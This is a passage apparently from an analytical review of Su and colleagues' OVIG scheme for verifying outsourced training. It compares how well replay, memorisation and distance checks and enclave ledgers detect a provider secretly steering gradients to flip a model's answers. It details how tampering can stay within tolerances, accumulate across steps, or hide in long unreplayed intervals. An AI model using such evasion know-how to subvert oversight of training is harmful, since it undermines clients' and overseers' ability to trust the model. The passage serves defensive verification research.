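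With no successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 3% per model, but the attacks fell so far short that luck is unlikely to explain the result. The choice of attack is a greater concern. Su and colleagues describe it as based on projected gradient descent, but it always pushes in the direction of *G*_target and searches only for the best strength. A provider could instead search for a direction that changes the target's score a lot but barely changes the gradients the committee compares. Su and colleagues also leave out attacks on the optimiser's state, such as AdamW's running averages of past gradients, which influence every later update.

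### The same attack against other checks

Su and colleagues gave the provider the same task under three other checks, using simplified versions of each.

- **Memorisation (PoTD):** A model usually does better on examples it has just seen. The verifier tests whether the loss on the claimed training data fell more than the loss on other data.
- **Replication (RTTD):** Six honest servers repeat ten-step stretches of the training. The verifier compares how their models and the provider's respond when parts of some reference texts are hidden.
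- **Distance (proof-of-learning):** The verifier compares the final weights by Euclidean distance, with the largest distance between honest replays as the tolerance.

The results below are for Qwen3-4B, with one-step intervals for the last two checks.

| Check | Largest permitted λ, roughly | Mean rise in target's score | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 1 | 0.29 | 86% |
| Replication | 0.1 | 0.01 | 64% |
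| Distance | 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0% |
| OVIG | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0% |

The memorisation check did nothing to stop the attack, because the provider did train on the claimed data and only added something. The replication check limited the attack somewhat, but it compares behaviour on reference texts, which may reveal little about one chosen answer. The exact success rates deserve some caution, because a mean rise of 0.01 could overturn 64% of the answers only if most of the gaps were tiny, and the figures from the main test imply typical gaps of 0.2 to 0.3. The order of the four checks is easier to trust, because the attack strengths they permit differ so much.

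Proof-of-learning's distance check did well here because Su and colleagues calibrated it tightly and replayed one step at a time. Replaying more steps at a time requires a looser tolerance, which gives a provider more room to tamper. The next table shows the attack's success rate against the distance check.

| Steps per interval | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
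| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under OVIG, the rate was 0% for all three models at every length. This is good evidence that a profile of gradient differences tolerates long replays better than a single distance between weights. It is weaker evidence about how small gradient changes accumulate. The attack that Su and colleagues describe lasts 100 steps, which would span 100 intervals if each interval were one step, but only a twentieth of a 2,000-step interval.

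### How far the pushes could add up

Under OVIG, the target's score on Qwen3-4B rose by 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ in 100 steps. As a rough estimate, if it kept rising at that rate, overturning a 60–40 decision, where the scores differ by 0.4, would take about 12 million steps. The insurer's fine-tuning takes 6,250 steps, which would raise the score by only about 0.0002.

This estimate assumes that each of Su and colleagues' 100 training steps pushed towards all 100 of their targets, but their description also fits a run in which each step pushed towards a different target. If so, a provider that concentrated on one target could work up to 100 times as fast and overturn the decision in about 120,000 steps. That is still far more steps than the insurer's job takes, but it is within the million-step run that Su and colleagues use to estimate costs.

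Su and colleagues recommend the longest interval that meets the client's security needs and suggest a permitted strength of 10⁻⁴ or less as a practical reference. In the comparison above, a strength of about 10⁻⁴ raised the target's score by 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ in 100 steps. At that rate, closing a gap of 0.4 would take about 300,000 steps, or 3,000 if the 100 steps were divided among the targets, which is less than half of the insurer's run. They did not test pushing towards a single answer throughout a long run, which would show which estimate is closer.

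Small gradient changes seem to affect the model in proportion to their size. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared changes of many sizes, each starting from the same state of training, with the largest 100,000 times stronger than the smallest. The effect was proportional to within 0.1% in every case.

### Keeping a running total

Ge and colleagues warn that tolerated deviations can accumulate without bound, and their system limits their total. It verifies differentially private training, which caps each example's gradient and adds random noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, so a company might secretly steer training towards the model it would get without noise. An untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and an enclave recomputes a random 10% of the steps, choosing each only after the GPU commits to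 its result.

The enclave measures each deviation as a share of the maximum gradient length and adds it to a ledger. For the RoBERTa language models tested, an ordinary step may deviate by up to 0.0016, but training stops once the total over the checked steps exceeds 0.088. A provider that always stayed just below the per-step limit would reach the limit on the total in 55 checked steps, or about 550 training steps.

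Some honest steps deviate more, usually because an example's gradient is very close to the cap. The enclave recomputes those steps in float64 and accepts deviations up to about 0.012, but no more than 25 times in a run.

Deviations are measured in units of the maximum gradient's length. With the ledger and the counter in place, a provider whose tolerated deviations add up to more than 5.5 units has at most a 5% chance of escaping detection. Without them, a provider that deviated by 0.012 units at every step could reach about 180 units in 15,000 steps, which is roughly the length of the paper's longest runs.

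The ledger has to allow for honest error, which also adds up, so a longer run needs a larger allowance. The ledger limits the size of the deviation but not the harm it does. Ge and colleagues found that 50 forged steps improved accuracy by less than one point on all but one of their tasks, which suggests that a company that wants a generally better model would gain little from forging steps. A provider that wants to change one answer might need a much smaller deviation.

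OVIG keeps no such total. It also discards the sign of each difference, so it cannot detect whether the differences in several intervals point the same way. A committee that kept the signs could average the differences across the intervals it replays, much as Karimireddy and colleagues average gradients over time. Rounding differences would partly cancel, but two types of GPU may also differ consistently, and the committee would have to measure that difference first.

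### Benchmark scores barely move

A client could skip the replay and just test the finished model. To find out whether that would help, Su and colleagues trained ResNet-152 and Qwen3-4B for 10,000 steps each, with and without a targeted attack. The attacker picked ten targets per model and altered 100 steps for each target. The attack succeeded on all ten targets in both models.

ResNet-152's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%. Qwen3-4B's next-token accuracy rose by 0.024 percentage points, but the share of whole sequences it reproduced exactly fell by half a percentage point, to 4%. A client would have no reason to suspect tampering from changes this small, since ordinary differences between training runs could easily produce them.

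### What longer intervals save

Su and colleagues estimated the computation and storage needed for a million training steps on one layer of Qwen3-4B, with a committee of five replaying 5% of the intervals. With one-step intervals, the job would take 16.5 times as much computation as unverified training, mostly because the committee would have to load and authenticate 50,000 intervals. With 2,000-step intervals, the committee would replay 25 of 500, and the job would take 14.3% more computation than unverified training. The provider's storage would fall from 90.6 TiB to 46.5 GiB.

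They also compared OVIG with the exact replay system that Srivastava and colleagues built from logged rounding decisions. They estimate that its verification overhead is 4.75 times OVIG's and that it stores and sends about 1,150 times as much data. The storage gap is partly due to the job training only 0.6% of the model. OVIG saves just those weights, while the other system has to log rounding throughout the model. If the provider trained all 4 billion weights in float32, each state OVIG saves would take 16 GB, and the 2,000-step version would need about 8 TB.

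Exact replay on matching hardware compares better. Nearly all of the 13% to 50% slowdown that Xia and colleagues measured came from forcing the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order. Hashing and saving the records added less than 1%. Those figures exclude the replay itself, which OVIG's 14.3% includes. But a client that can find a verifier with the same GPU type and software may pay only moderately more for a check with no tolerance.

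### Deposits and penalties

A committee that replays 25 of 500 intervals misses a single altered interval 95% of the time. The attack in the benchmark test needed only 100 altered steps per target, and a provider could try to fit them all into one 2,000-step interval. The changes could then exceed the tolerance and would probably still go undetected. To deter this, OVIG relies on a deposit that the provider pays before the job starts and loses, partly or entirely, if the committee rejects an interval.

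Let *C* be the cost of honest training, *C*′ the cost of cheating, *V* what the provider gains privately if the cheating succeeds, and *R* its payment for the job. If *p* is the chance of detection and η the chance that an honest job fails, honest work pays better when the penalty *L* satisfies

*L* > [(*C* − *C*′) + (1 − *p*)*V*] / (*p* − η) − *R*

For the million-step job with 2,000-step intervals, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $2,436 if the committee replays 1% of the intervals, $493 at 5% and $256 at 10%. Each deposit is close to $24, about what the training itself costs, divided by the share replayed, plus the committee's fee. The deposits therefore appear to be set for a provider whose only gain from cheating would be saving the whole cost of training.

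A saboteur might instead use a hidden change to get a fraudulent $100,000 claim approved. With a 5% chance of detection and the 0.5% chance of false rejection that Su and colleagues assume, deterring this would require a penalty of about 0.95 × $100,000 / 0.045, or $2.1 million. An honest provider would then expect to lose more than $10,000 to false rejections on a job that costs $24 to run, so it would either refuse the job or charge for the risk. Replaying half of the intervals would reduce the required penalty to about $101,000.

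The formula works only if *p* is larger than η. When a provider keeps every change inside the tolerance, the committee rejects the tampered work barely more often than honest work, and no deposit is large enough to deter the provider.
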